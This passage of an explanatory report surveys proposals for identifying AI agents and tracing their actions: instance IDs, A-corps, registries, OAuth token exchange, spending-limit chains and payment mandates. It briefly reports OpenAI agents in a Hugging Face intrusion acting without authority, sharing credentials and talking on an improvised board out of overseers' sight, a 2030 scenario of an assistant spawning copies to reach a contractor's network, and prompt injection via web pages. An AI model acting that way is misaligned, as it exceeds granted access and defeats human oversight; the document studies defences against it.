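An ID consists of attributes and an identifier in the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. All instances of a system share a system identifier, and each has its own instance identifier. If the travel company from Ana's booking called its system `travel4`, one of its chats might be `travel4:1001`. The system identifier has to change when the company replaces the underlying model, so ChatGPT running on GPT-4 would have a different one from ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. The format works only if no two companies choose the same system identifier, so someone would have to assign or check them.

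An ID can also include or link to attributes, which are any other information about the instance, such as its past incidents, test results, system prompt and memory, or relationships to other instances. An attribute could be a certificate from an auditor who has checked the instance's history for planted instructions, although the auditor would then see the whole conversation. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with three attributes: the system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and links to related instances.

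A website would receive the ID along with the agent's request, and a user might see it by hovering over an icon in the chat window. Auditors and regulators would usually get it later, from the website, the user or records. Not everyone should see every attribute. For example, the user's legal name, if the ID contains it, may be suitable only for government authorities. A company can hide such details from most recipients, but it cannot easily control what a recipient passes on.

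The proposal doesn't specify how long an ID should remain accessible after the instance has stopped. Chan and colleagues expect this to depend on storage capacity and on the field, and point out that banks must keep certain records for set periods. For tracing, the period has to be longer than the delay before anyone complains. The Australian government learned of the access to its Medicare portal after 84 days, so an ID that expired after 30 days would not have helped it.

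### When a chat gets a new ID

Chan and colleagues base their rules for new IDs mostly on whether earlier events can still affect what an instance does.

Under the proposal, a new chat gets a new ID. If a user reopens a saved chat, the tentative suggestion is to keep the old ID, because the earlier conversation still influences the answers. If a user asks for a second answer to the same question and carries on from both, the chat splits into two branches. These share a past but no longer affect each other unless they interact or change something they have in common, such as a bank account. Each branch gets its own ID and a link to its ancestor, the instance it came from. The ancestor's ID can also link to its descendants.

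A composite is a new instance made from existing ones. For example, two people might use a program that makes their instances debate each other and then reports the result to both. The composite gets a new ID with links to its parts, which can keep running separately. Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a customer's own data, can change the behaviour of every instance that runs on the new version, so that version gets a new system identifier with a link to the old one.

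A company can apply these rules only to what it can see. A user could write a program that puts the same question to two instances and combines the answers, and the company running them would not know that the composite existed. It is even easier to paste an old conversation into a new chat, which breaks the link between the two. The company could look for such copies by comparing a user's chats, but Chan and colleagues consider this more invasive and perhaps appropriate only when the stakes are high.

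### Tracing a complaint through the links

Suppose Ana reaches Costa Rica after all and asks the travel company's agent to plan a week there. It suggests a beach holiday. She asks for another answer, and it suggests a tour of volcanoes. She keeps both conversations open. In the volcano branch, the agent starts two sub-agents. One runs on the travel company's system and compares buses. The other belongs to a messaging company and writes to hotels.

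| ID | Instance | Ancestor | Descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| travel4:1001 | Ana's original session | None | travel4:1002, travel4:1003 |
| travel4:1002 | Branch with the beach holiday | travel4:1001 | None |
| travel4:1003 | Branch with the volcano tour | travel4:1001 | travel4:1004, mail2:58 |
| travel4:1004 | Sub-agent that compares buses | travel4:1003 | None |
| mail2:58 | Sub-agent that writes to hotels | travel4:1003 | None |

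Overnight, a hotel receives 40 identical booking requests, all with the ID mail2:58. The hotel complains to the messaging company, which can stop that instance without affecting its other instances. The ancestor link on mail2:58 leads to travel4:1003, so the messaging company forwards the complaint to the travel company. The travel company follows the next link to travel4:1001 and finds Ana's account. It can rule out the beach branch, which started no sub-agents. It may also want to check travel4:1004, because the same branch started it and may have given it the same faulty instruction.

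The links do not show who was at fault for the messages. Either the volcano branch asked for 40 requests or the sub-agent malfunctioned, and the two companies would need their logs to find out which.

An ancestor link also records who started an instance, which may not be who gave it orders. During the Hugging Face intrusion, one coordinating agent assigned work to many others without authority to do so. Ancestor links would probably have led from those agents to OpenAI's test and missed the coordinator. Chan and colleagues propose that instances include their IDs in messages to each other, which would help if the messages went through a system that added the IDs. But OpenAI's agents wrote to each other on a message board they had improvised, where nothing would have added them.

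### Checking that an ID is genuine

A website can rely on an ID only if the ID arrived unchanged, the company named as its author wrote it, it belongs to the instance that presented it, and that company is trustworthy. An attacker can try to alter an ID, forge one in a company's name, or present one that belongs to another instance.

An attacker could also tamper with the ID on its way to the website, perhaps to remove a past incident. Chan and colleagues rely on the encryption that already protects most web traffic to prevent this. That encryption covers one connection at a time, so a company that relays the ID could still alter it. A digital signature on the ID would reveal the change.

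ID spoofing means making up an ID and claiming that, say, the travel company issued it. The travel company can prevent this by signing its IDs, provided a trusted third party has confirmed which public key belongs to the company.

Instance spoofing is harder to stop, because the attacker copies a genuine ID to a different agent and the signature is still valid. The defence is to tie the ID to what the instance sends. C2PA, a technical standard for recording where images and other content came from, offers a way to do this. The company could sign the ID together with a hash of each message. If the attacker attached the ID to a new message, the hash would not match. The attacker could still resend an old message, so the signed part should also contain the time or a new number chosen by the website.

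No technical check can satisfy the fourth condition, and the paper sets it aside. The paper also distinguishes a genuine ID from an accurate one. By April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card. An ID that linked to that card could pass every check and still give the reader an outdated description.

### The scam-call scenario

Chan and colleagues test their proposal on a hypothetical crime in which a user tells an agent to carry out telephone scams. The agent starts several sub-agents, possibly at different AI companies, and each one gives its ID to a telephone service, which stores the ID in its record of every call. When victims complain, the telephone service alerts the police, who contact the companies named in the IDs, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links to the first agent and its user.

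Without IDs, the police could ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' IP addresses, if the telephone service had recorded them, but this would take more time and effort. The paper concedes that in this case IDs might only speed up an investigation that was already possible.

A larger problem is that scammers have good reason to avoid IDs. They can choose an AI company that doesn't issue them, or run the agents themselves. The telephone service could refuse to connect agents without IDs, but Chan and colleagues recommend, as a general policy, that such agents keep their access to services, possibly with a limit on how often they can use them. A limit would hinder a scam that depends on thousands of calls, but it would not identify the scammer.

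IDs look more useful when the user has nothing to hide. In another of the paper's scenarios, an agent that recommends films and products malfunctions and starts to spam online forums. One forum can revoke the agent's API token or block its IP address, but the agent can keep spamming others. If every forum reported the same ID, the company that runs the agent would see that the complaints concerned one instance and could shut it down. Warning the user might also work, unless the user has many agents and rarely checks them.

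### When an agent remains the same

A chat has a fairly clear beginning and end, but an agent may run for years. Suppose the travel company replaces its agent's model in March, rewrites the instructions in June and clears the memory in September. By December, little remains of January's agent except its name and accounts. Whether it is still the same agent is a version of the philosophical puzzle called the Ship of Theseus, in which a ship's planks are replaced one by one until none of the originals is left.

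*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) lists this among six reasons why AI agents are hard to count. In its opening story, set in 2030, a man lets an assistant improve his slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults a rival company's model and sends out small, cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI tells the man that his home has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the build number of the agent that authorised the connection. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent because they began identically, or as 18 because each had its own task and memory.

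The rules in *IDs for AI Systems* partly answer this. A new model requires a new system identifier, but the system prompt and memory are attributes, so an instance could keep its identifier when they change. Chan and colleagues observe that the exact boundary matters less if the IDs have ancestor links, because an investigator can trace the earlier history either way. For the travel company's agent, this would mean linking the versions before and after each change.

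A company's stated rule may also differ from the one its software applies. In *Operational Identity*, Case (2026) gives the example of a version number that goes up with every edit. The software then treats two records as different things even though the official policy counts them as the same.

Arbel and colleagues argue that how to count AI systems depends on the reason for counting them. What they call thin identity links an action to a responsible human, and they place instance IDs among the proposals that could provide it. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can penalise the right one. They argue that punishing humans will not be enough, because people who use agents cannot foresee or supervise everything the agents do.

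They illustrate thick identity with identical twins, one of whom always gets the blame for what the other does. If the twins care only about themselves, punishing one will not deter the other. If they want the same things and don't care which of them succeeds, one will happily take the blame while the other carries on. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Nobody can reliably tell which copies of an AI system share a goal.

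### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid that question by creating a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Identifiable humans would own it and AI systems would run it. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

When the owners set up an A-corp, they would give an AI manager a private key. Whatever the manager signed with that key would legally be an act of the A-corp. The manager could also issue tokens that let other AI systems act for the A-corp within limits, such as a $100 spending cap. After an incident, investigators would find the token used for the action, follow the chain of tokens back to the main key, and look up the A-corp and its owners. They would not need to decide whether the same AI had used the token each time.

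| What changes | Instance ID | A-corp |
|---|---|---|
| The company replaces the model | New system identifier | Same A-corp |
| The company rewrites the instructions or clears the memory | Probably the same identifier, with new attributes | Same A-corp |
| Someone copies the agent | New ID with a link to the original | Same A-corp if the copy holds its key or token; otherwise no legal identity |
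| Another company's sub-agent joins | Separate ID with an ancestor link | Same A-corp while the sub-agent uses its token |

If Ana wanted a refund, the A-corp would be more useful to her than an instance ID, because she could sue it even if every instance that handled her booking had disappeared. An engineer trying to find out why the agent chose California would need the instance ID. A company could combine the two approaches by giving every instance its own token and recording the instance's ID in it.

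The A-corp's owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, so a victim might find the right A-corp and discover that it had no money. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already hold owners personally liable when they have underfunded a company or used it to hide fraud. The law scholar Lynn LoPucki wants to ban businesses run by algorithms because he thinks they would mostly serve criminals. Arbel and colleagues answer that an A-corp would have to disclose its owners, which many American states do not require of limited liability companies.

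Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to produce thick identity as well. An AI manager needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, so it should share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps that shared control carelessly would lose their assets and disappear. There is little evidence for this prediction about future agents. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models react to changing legal penalties, but an agent that responds to a fine may still be a poor judge of other agents' goals. The proposal's simpler benefit, being able to trace an action to a human owner, does not depend on the prediction.

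### Objections

People who run agents on their own computers have no company to issue IDs for them. Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates. This would help honest users, who might otherwise lose access to websites that required IDs. Someone like MJ Rathbun's operator could choose not to apply. Even an operator who did apply would still control the software, and could leave out a sub-agent or start again with a clean record.

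Websites could refuse agents without IDs, but they would have to recognise the agents first. The paper suggests asking for an ID from any visitor who fails a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs, though it acknowledges that software was already getting better at passing such tests in 2024.

An honest user might also lend an ID to someone else. Chan and colleagues think the risk of lasting damage to the ID's reputation would discourage this. That seems doubtful for ordinary chats, because each new chat gets a new ID and the old one's reputation soon stops mattering. The deterrent is more plausible when an agent keeps its ID for years or the ID can be traced to the user. A user could also keep the ID and hand over what the agent bought with it, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager, and the paper offers no good way to prevent this.

 

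An official-looking ID could make investigators too confident and lead to false accusations. If the checks failed, an attacker's agent could send spam under an innocent user's ID, and that user might lack the money or expertise to show what had gone wrong. Chan and colleagues reply that everyone who can access an ID should be able to see when it has been compromised, and that investigators should probably never treat an ID as conclusive evidence. A stolen A-corp key would be more serious, because the law would treat whatever the thief signed as the A-corp's own act.

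Governments could also misuse IDs by forcing companies to reveal who used a particular instance, or by imposing rules on instances directly. Long-lasting IDs could let businesses track users as cookies do. If most agents dealt only with agents that had IDs, people who disliked these risks would have little choice but to use them. To reduce the risks, Chan and colleagues propose limiting what IDs contain and who can see that information, and requiring IDs only where agents can do substantial harm.

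Arbel and colleagues are more comfortable with state power. They compare A-corps to earlier efforts by states to identify their subjects, as when Spanish administrators in the Philippines handed out catalogues of approved surnames so that a clerk could tell from a name where someone was from. The comparison is apt, but it also supports the objection, because the same governments used names to tax and conscript people.

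### Registries and working systems

A registry lets anyone look up an identifier and find the public key or owner behind it. Arbel and colleagues want a national registry of A-corps. An agent would sign its request, and the other party would check the signature against the registered key, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. The owner's name could stay hidden from that party unless investigators needed it.

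The proposal would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that take significant actions in public, and require businesses to check that the agents they deal with are registered. Market pressure would not protect people who never chose to deal with an agent, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle. Some businesses would also rather not know whom they are dealing with.

In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) prefer a registry without a central authority, generally on a blockchain, which is a shared database that is very hard to alter. Each agent would have an identifier derived from its own public key. They argue that a central registrar would not suit agents that people can copy and retire at machine speed, across platforms that don't trust each other. Arbel and colleagues reject blockchains because the technology is known for anonymity and for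 avoiding government involvement.

The decentralised design needs a separate credential to tie an agent to its human owner. Ramil and colleagues also assume that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost, so a registry entry alone would not stop one person from running a thousand agents.

The framework proposed by Ramil and colleagues also records measures of the agent's behaviour and a hash of the model, which is the same for all agents from one release. A change in behaviour can be a sign that someone has swapped the model, but an ambiguous one. In one of their examples, an agent that should respond within 200 milliseconds takes 220, which might mean a different model or a busy server. Only the key-based identifier is unique to each instance, and it stops being unique if someone copies the private key along with the agent. Otsuka and colleagues conclude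 that the only way to enforce an instance's uniqueness is to tie it to particular hardware. Ramil and colleagues leave out secure hardware so that their framework will work on more systems.

The most mature technology in the April 2026 survey by Otsuka and colleagues identifies running programs. Under a standard called SPIFFE, software checks a program's properties and then issues it a short-lived certificate. Companies can use SPIFFE to distinguish thousands of copies of an agent running at once. HashiCorp has built support for it into Vault, its product for storing passwords and keys. But a running program is not quite what *IDs for AI Systems* calls an instance. One program may serve many customers, and a single conversation may move between computers, so a company would still need its own records to match a certificate to Ana's chat.

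Other companies sell products that verify agents or help websites decide whether to accept them. Otsuka and colleagues found that these products use incompatible credentials and rely on different authorities, and that no single standard covers an agent from registration to retirement. SPIFFE also deals only with identity, so the airline could not use it to check whether Ana had authorised a flight to California.

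## Credentials that show on whose behalf an agent acts

To check whether Ana had given her travel agent permission to book, the airline would need a delegated credential. This is signed data that identifies the principal, the agent and the actions the agent may take for the principal. Most of the technology predates AI agents, because people have long let one program use another on their behalf, as when a calendar app reads someone's email. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that publishes guidance on computer security, is working out how much of this technology suits AI agents.

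### The NIST project

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) is a concept paper for a proposed project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products. The paper covers identification (establishing which agent is present), authentication (checking that it really is that agent) and authorization (deciding what it may do).

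The original scope was agents inside companies and government agencies. The paper's possible examples are agents that manage calendars and documents, analyse security data, or write and deploy software. Booth and colleagues left agents from untrusted outside sources for a possible later phase, which excluded the airline's problem with Ana's agent and GitHub's problem with MJ Rathbun.

The paper names six standards or groups of standards that the project might use.

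| Standard | What it does |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Gives agents a common way to find and use outside tools and data |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Let a program use a service within limits, by means of tokens |
| OpenID Connect | Adds identity tokens to OAuth, so that a service can learn who logged in |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Give running programs identities that others can check |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across several systems |
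| Next Generation Access Control | Decides who may use what, from the attributes of users and data |

Much of the paper consists of questions, such as whether the information in an agent's identity should stay fixed or change with each task, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. Booth and colleagues also ask how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need, and what should happen when an agent combines data. For example, an employee may be entitled to see a list of job titles and a list of salary bands, but not the table an agent could make by joining them.

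The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* (Kotz) summarises comments from two industry coalitions. The coalitions want the terms of each delegation to be open to audit, and records that separate what the human intended from what the agent did.

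On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles in a post titled *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and temporary access and an audit trail that it cannot alter. The principles cover consumer uses as well as business ones, so the project's scope has widened since February. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully satisfy all ten.

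The project has not yet produced a tested design. Its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites further feedback. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) A draft project description is still to come, and NIST plans to finish with a practice guide containing working examples.

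### Using the principal's login or a separate credential

The quickest way for Ana to let an agent into her airline account is to give it her password. The airline then could not tell her actions from the agent's, as in her original booking, so neither she nor the airline could prove who had chosen California. The password also gives the agent access to everything else in the account, perhaps including her passport number, and she can lock the agent out only by changing the password.

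NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, criticises this practice as an old mistake that agents have made common again. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. It also warns about agents that run on a person's computer under that person's user account. Such an agent can do whatever the person can do there, and the records will attribute its commands to the person.

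Security engineers call the first arrangement impersonation and the second delegation. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the credential shows that it is acting for Ana. Impersonation can happen without a shared password, because a service can issue a valid token, with a narrow scope and a short life, that names only Ana. Such a token would protect her account better than a password would, but, like a password, it would not show whether she or the agent had acted.

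Delegated credentials can still leak. Many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. When OpenAI's agents posted working Hugging Face credentials to each other, any agent that copied them could use them. One remedy is Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the issuer ties the token to a private key. The agent must sign each request with that key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse in September.

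Companies can impose such rules on their own agents more easily than on their customers' agents. NIST concedes that a business has little control over the identity of a consumer's agent and may struggle to tell it from a person, especially if the consumer has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at credentials that tie agents to their users, but the work is at an early stage. People will probably keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

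### How a program gets its own identity

An agent needs its own identity before anyone can delegate to it. SPIFFE, the standard that gives running programs (called workloads) short-lived certificates, can supply one. In a typical system, the company first lists its programs and the properties that identify them, such as the file a program started from and the machine it runs on. When a program requests an identity, software on that machine inspects it and compares the findings with the list. This check is a form of attestation, which provides evidence about what software is running and where.

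The program does not have to keep a permanent password in a file, where another agent might find it. The company can also replace a shared login, like the one OpenAI's agents used for Artifactory, with a separate identity for each workload. But if it registers a thousand copies of the travel agent under one name, its logs may show only that name.

A SPIFFE identity comes from one organisation's issuing system. Another organisation can check it only after obtaining that system's public keys and deciding to trust them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many internet standards, has a working group called Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) that is developing ways for workloads to identify themselves across systems and organisations.

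### Exchanging one token for another

Once the agent has an identity, Ana can give it permission through OAuth, the standard behind the screens where people let an app use their account at another company. Ana logs in to the airline and clicks "allow". The airline's authorization server (the software that issues tokens) then gives the agent a token without revealing her password.

Basic OAuth suits one person and one app. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extended it to chains of programs. The standard dates from 2020, before today's AI agents, but it describes one party acting for another through intermediaries.

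Suppose the travel agent asks the fare agent to book Ana's seat directly, instead of only finding it. The exchange could work like this:

1. The travel agent calls the fare agent and passes along the token that represents Ana's permission.
2. The fare agent sends this token to the authorization server as the "subject token", which identifies the person it wants to act for. It adds an "actor token", which identifies the fare agent itself, and states which service it wants to use and for what.
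3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether the fare agent may act for Ana. The subject token can include an entry called `may_act`, which names a party that has permission to do so.
4. If the server agrees, it issues a new signed token for the airline's booking service.
5. The fare agent presents the new token with its booking request.

The contents of the new token might look like this, with names in place of the longer identifiers that a real system would use:

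```
{
  "iss": "airline-login",
  "aud": "airline-booking",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "flights:search flights:book",
  "exp": 1796135400,
  "act": {
    "sub": "fare-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "travel-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first two lines give the token's issuer and the service it is for. The subject, `sub`, is Ana. The scope allows the holder to search for and book flights. The expiry time, `exp`, is given in seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 14:30 UTC on 1 December 2026. The outer `act` entry names the current actor, the fare agent. The entry nested inside it names the travel agent, which acted earlier. Each further step would add another level of nesting, with the oldest actor always innermost.

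An investigator who found this token in the airline's records could see that two agents had been involved and in what order. In Ana's original booking, the airline had no record of the fare agent.

However, when the airline's booking service decides whether to allow a request, the standard lets it consider only the token's main entries and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the service would violate the standard if it refused a request because it distrusted the travel company named in the nested entry. The authorization server could still refuse to issue the token.

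An investigator also has a good practical reason to be cautious about the nested names. The travel agent did not sign its own entry. The server that issued the latest token signed all of it with a single signature, which would still be valid if that server had left out an agent or recorded the wrong one.

The standard also makes the history optional. A program can leave out the actor token, but it can then obtain only an impersonation token, which names no separate actor. Even when a program supplies an actor token, the server decides whether to issue a token that names both parties. A company can therefore use token exchange correctly and still be unable to tell its agents from its customers.

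Cancelling permission can also be difficult. An exchange does not normally invalidate the old token, and cancelling the old token does not automatically cancel the new one. If Ana changes her mind at 14:10, the fare agent's token may keep working until 14:30. Short lifetimes reduce the problem, and one example token in the standard lasts 60 seconds. But an agent that works overnight would then need fresh tokens, and someone must decide whether it can get them while Ana is asleep.

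### A spending limit that shrinks at each step

A principal usually wants a sub-agent to have less authority than the agent that delegated to it, which engineers call attenuation. The scope in the sample token, `flights:book`, is too crude for this because it doesn't specify a price. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request more detailed permissions, which could include an amount and a currency. But the receiver also needs a way to check that each agent passed on no more authority than it had.

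Suppose Ana is now in Costa Rica and lets her travel agent spend up to 500 dollars on outings. The travel agent lets a tour company's agent spend up to 200 dollars of that on a trip to a volcano. The tour agent then lets a third company's agent spend up to 50 dollars of the 200 on the bus ticket.

| Step | Who signs | Who receives authority | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Travel agent | $500 |
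| 2 | Travel agent | Tour agent | $200 |
| 3 | Tour agent | Ticket agent | $50 |

In one possible design, every step produces a signed record that contains the new limit, the public key of the agent that receives the authority, and a hash of the previous record. The ticket agent sends all three records to the bus company with its request for a 45-dollar ticket.

The bus company first checks Ana's signature. It then checks that the key named in record 1 signed record 2, and that the key named in record 2 signed record 3. Next it checks that no limit is higher than the one before it (500, then 200, then 50). The ticket costs less than 50 dollars, so the price is acceptable. Finally, the ticket agent signs a new random number from the bus company to show that it holds the key named in record 3 and has not merely copied the records.

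Now suppose the tour agent writes 300 dollars in record 3. Its signature is valid, but the bus company rejects the chain because 300 is more than the 200 allowed in the previous record. The company has to compare neighbouring records to notice this. If it compared only the first and last limits, it would miss the error, because 300 is less than Ana's 500.

The tour agent could try to hide the problem by changing record 2 to 400 dollars, but then the travel agent's signature would no longer match. It could also leave out record 2 and attach its own record directly to Ana's, but Ana's record names the travel agent's key, and the tour agent cannot sign with that key. The bus company can apply similar checks to expiry dates or to a list of permitted purchases.

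RFC 8693 does not provide these checks. A server may well refuse to widen a permission when it exchanges a token, but the bus company has to trust that it has refused. Other designs come closer, such as macaroons, a type of credential that researchers at Google and elsewhere described in 2014. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions that later holders cannot remove. In the basic form, though, only a party with the issuer's secret key can verify a macaroon, so a bus company unknown to the issuer could not do so.

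Even a perfect check of the chain does not enforce a total budget. The tour agent could give ten ticket agents 50 dollars each, although it had only 200 dollars to give. Each chain would show 500, then 200, then 50, so ten different sellers could accept them. The ticket agent could also use its record at two bus companies on the same morning. Somebody has to keep a running total, and Ana's card company is probably best placed to do this because every payment passes through it.

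### When the chain enters another organisation

Inside one company, a single authorization server can identify every agent and record every exchange, but Ana's bus ticket involves at least four companies, some of which may not have dealt with each other before that morning. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) describes what goes wrong in such cases and what a solution would have to do. It is one person's draft for the WIMSE group, not a standard, and it deliberately proposes no mechanism.

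The bus company needs the tour company's public key to check its signature, and a shared directory could supply it. But the bus company must also decide whether the key belongs to the tour company or to a fraudster who registered a similar name. Reece argues that no technology can remove this second problem entirely, because at some point somebody has to link a key to a real organisation. The two companies need to do this only once, because when the tour company later changes its key, it can sign the new one with the old.

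The bus company could avoid some of the difficulty by checking every purchase with the travel company's server. That would slow each sale and prevent sales whenever the server was down. It would also tell the travel company every time and place its agent acted for Ana. Reece therefore wants the receiver to be able to decide from the credential and from data it has already stored.

With this approach, cancellations arrive late. If the bus company downloads a list of cancelled permissions every hour, Ana's agent might still buy a ticket at 9:50 with a permission she withdrew at 9:05. Reece's draft limits the delay by requiring the receiver to know how old its list is and to refuse requests once the list is too old. An hour may be tolerable for a 45-dollar bus ticket, but a bank transferring someone's savings would want a much shorter limit.

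Another danger is that the principal changes along the way. The tour agent serves many customers, and somebody might trick it into charging Ana's ticket to the account of another customer, Ben. Computer scientists call such an agent a confused deputy. It has permission to buy tickets, but not to spend Ben's money on Ana's trip. Reece wants receivers to check both that the agent may take this kind of action and that the principal is entitled to the particular account or data. They should also be able to check that no intermediary has replaced Ana's name with Ben's.

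Several other drafts try to fix parts of OAuth. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common form for the `act` entry, because different kinds of token represent delegation inconsistently. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a companion draft by McGuinness, would supplement the single signature with independently signed evidence of the earlier steps, so that the receiver need not rely on the latest issuer to have copied the history accurately.

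*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) instead defines six versions of an actor chain, which differ in how much of the chain the receiver sees and in whether it is merely declared or also verified. A tour company may want to hide part of the chain so that not every bus company knows which suppliers it uses. But a chain with names missing is less useful to an investigator, who would have to ask the companies that can see the rest.

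All of these are Internet-Drafts, which lapse after six months unless renewed or replaced. Reece concludes that no widely deployed mechanism yet lets a company verify, on its own, a narrowing chain that started in another organisation, while also supporting cancellation and a joint audit. Still, the drafts show that engineers from companies such as Oracle and JPMorgan Chase regard the existing `act` entry as inadequate.

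### Separate tokens for the user, the agent and the permission

Tobin South and colleagues proposed a fuller credential in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). It builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect and uses three tokens. A user token identifies the person. An agent token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits, as an instance ID can. A delegation token refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do for the user and until when.

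Separate tokens let a company replace one part without rebuilding everything. Ana could withdraw the delegation and keep her own login, or give the same agent a second, narrower permission for another job. An investigator would have a record of the permission itself, whereas the `act` entry in RFC 8693 may contain little more than a name.

People give agents instructions in ordinary language, which access-control software cannot enforce. South and colleagues also suggest using a model to translate these instructions into formal rules that people can inspect. Ana's "San José, under 500 dollars" might become a rule with a price limit of 500 dollars and the airport code SJO. If the model instead wrote SJC, the code for San Jose, California, Ana could catch the mistake before anyone bought a ticket. She would have to notice one wrong letter, so a good screen would also show the country.

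South was later lead editor of *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an October 2025 white paper from the OpenID Foundation, the industry body behind OpenID Connect. The paper finds existing standards adequate for fairly simple cases, such as one company's agent using a known set of tools, but less adequate for agents that work unattended for long periods, give work to other agents or operate across companies. It recommends explicit delegation over impersonation, and warns that agents that operate a website through its ordinary buttons can bypass the authorization that OAuth provides.

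In a reply to a separate NIST request in March 2026, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a continuing gap between the detailed control that people and agents expect from identity systems and what companies have implemented. The two 2025 papers therefore seem more useful as descriptions of what to build than as evidence that it works.

### Signed mandates in a payment dispute

Payments are a natural place to try such credentials, because card companies already have procedures for deciding who bears a loss. In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a proposed common method for agents to buy things. Its central idea is the mandate, a signed record of what the user authorised.

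In that first version, the type of mandate depends on whether the user is present at the time of purchase. If Ana is present, the airline signs the contents of the shopping cart, her device displays them, and she signs a cart mandate. If she wants the agent to buy while she is away, she signs an intent mandate beforehand that sets conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry time. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

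Suppose Ana had been present and had signed a cart that clearly listed a flight to San Jose, California. The airline could produce her signature, and her claim that the agent bought the wrong ticket would be weak. She might still have a complaint against the travel company if its agent had told her the flight went to Costa Rica.

Her position would be much better if she had been away and had signed an intent mandate for the airport SJO. The bank could compare the mandate with the ticket and see, without the fare agent's logs, that the purchase broke her conditions. It might still need those logs to decide whether the travel company or the fare company should repay her.

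The result is less clear if the intent mandate contained only the words "a flight to San José". In AP2's original design, the agent writes a description of the user's request and the user confirms it. The signature would prove that Ana had confirmed those words, but not which city they referred to. Who pays depends on the card network's rules, the contracts between the companies and consumer law, not on any mandate. A mandate does give the people who apply those rules better evidence than a log entry with Ana's name.

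### Valid permission and wrong actions

Reece states that checks on delegated authority cannot prevent an agent from misusing authority it really has. Suppose instructions planted in a web page cause the ticket agent to spend 48 dollars on a ticket for a stranger. All three records in Ana's chain remain valid, because the limits shrink correctly and every signature matches, and the bus company has done everything required of it.

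An agent may also have access that doesn't depend on its delegated token. If Ana gave the travel agent a token but ran it in a browser where she was logged in to the airline, it could use her session instead. An investigator might then find a valid chain for one purchase and wrongly assume that it also covered the next. To prevent this, whoever sets up the agent has to keep the principal's own logins away from it. The website can help by refusing to let agents use such logins, but only if it can recognise agents.

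Asking a person to approve important actions provides some protection. Reece's draft would tie each approval to one exact action, so that an agent could not use Ana's approval of a bus ticket to buy something else, or use the same approval twice. A signature can prove which details Ana's device committed her to, but not that she read or understood them. NIST adds that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" automatically. If an agent asks about everything, its records may contain many approvals that nobody thought about.

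For Ana's original flight, a complete chain would have shown that she authorised the travel agent to book a flight for under 500 dollars, and that the travel agent authorised the fare agent under the same or a lower limit. A 430-dollar ticket to California would still have passed unless somebody had also turned "San José, the capital of Costa Rica" into a condition the airline's software could check.

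## Amazon v. Perplexity and whether an agent must identify itself to a website

Delegated credentials can show a website that an agent is acting for a customer, but only if the agent presents them. The assistant in Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, could shop in a customer's Amazon account without telling Amazon that software was choosing the products. Amazon sued to stop it. In August 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Perplexity at a preliminary stage, mainly because it thought the customer, not Perplexity, had entered Amazon's computers.

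### How Comet's assistant shops

Suppose Ana is logged in to Amazon in Comet and asks the assistant to buy her a sun hat for under 30 dollars. Comet runs on her own computer, as Chrome does, and requests a page of hats from Amazon. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The assistant clicks, the browser requests another page, and this repeats until the assistant has ordered a hat.

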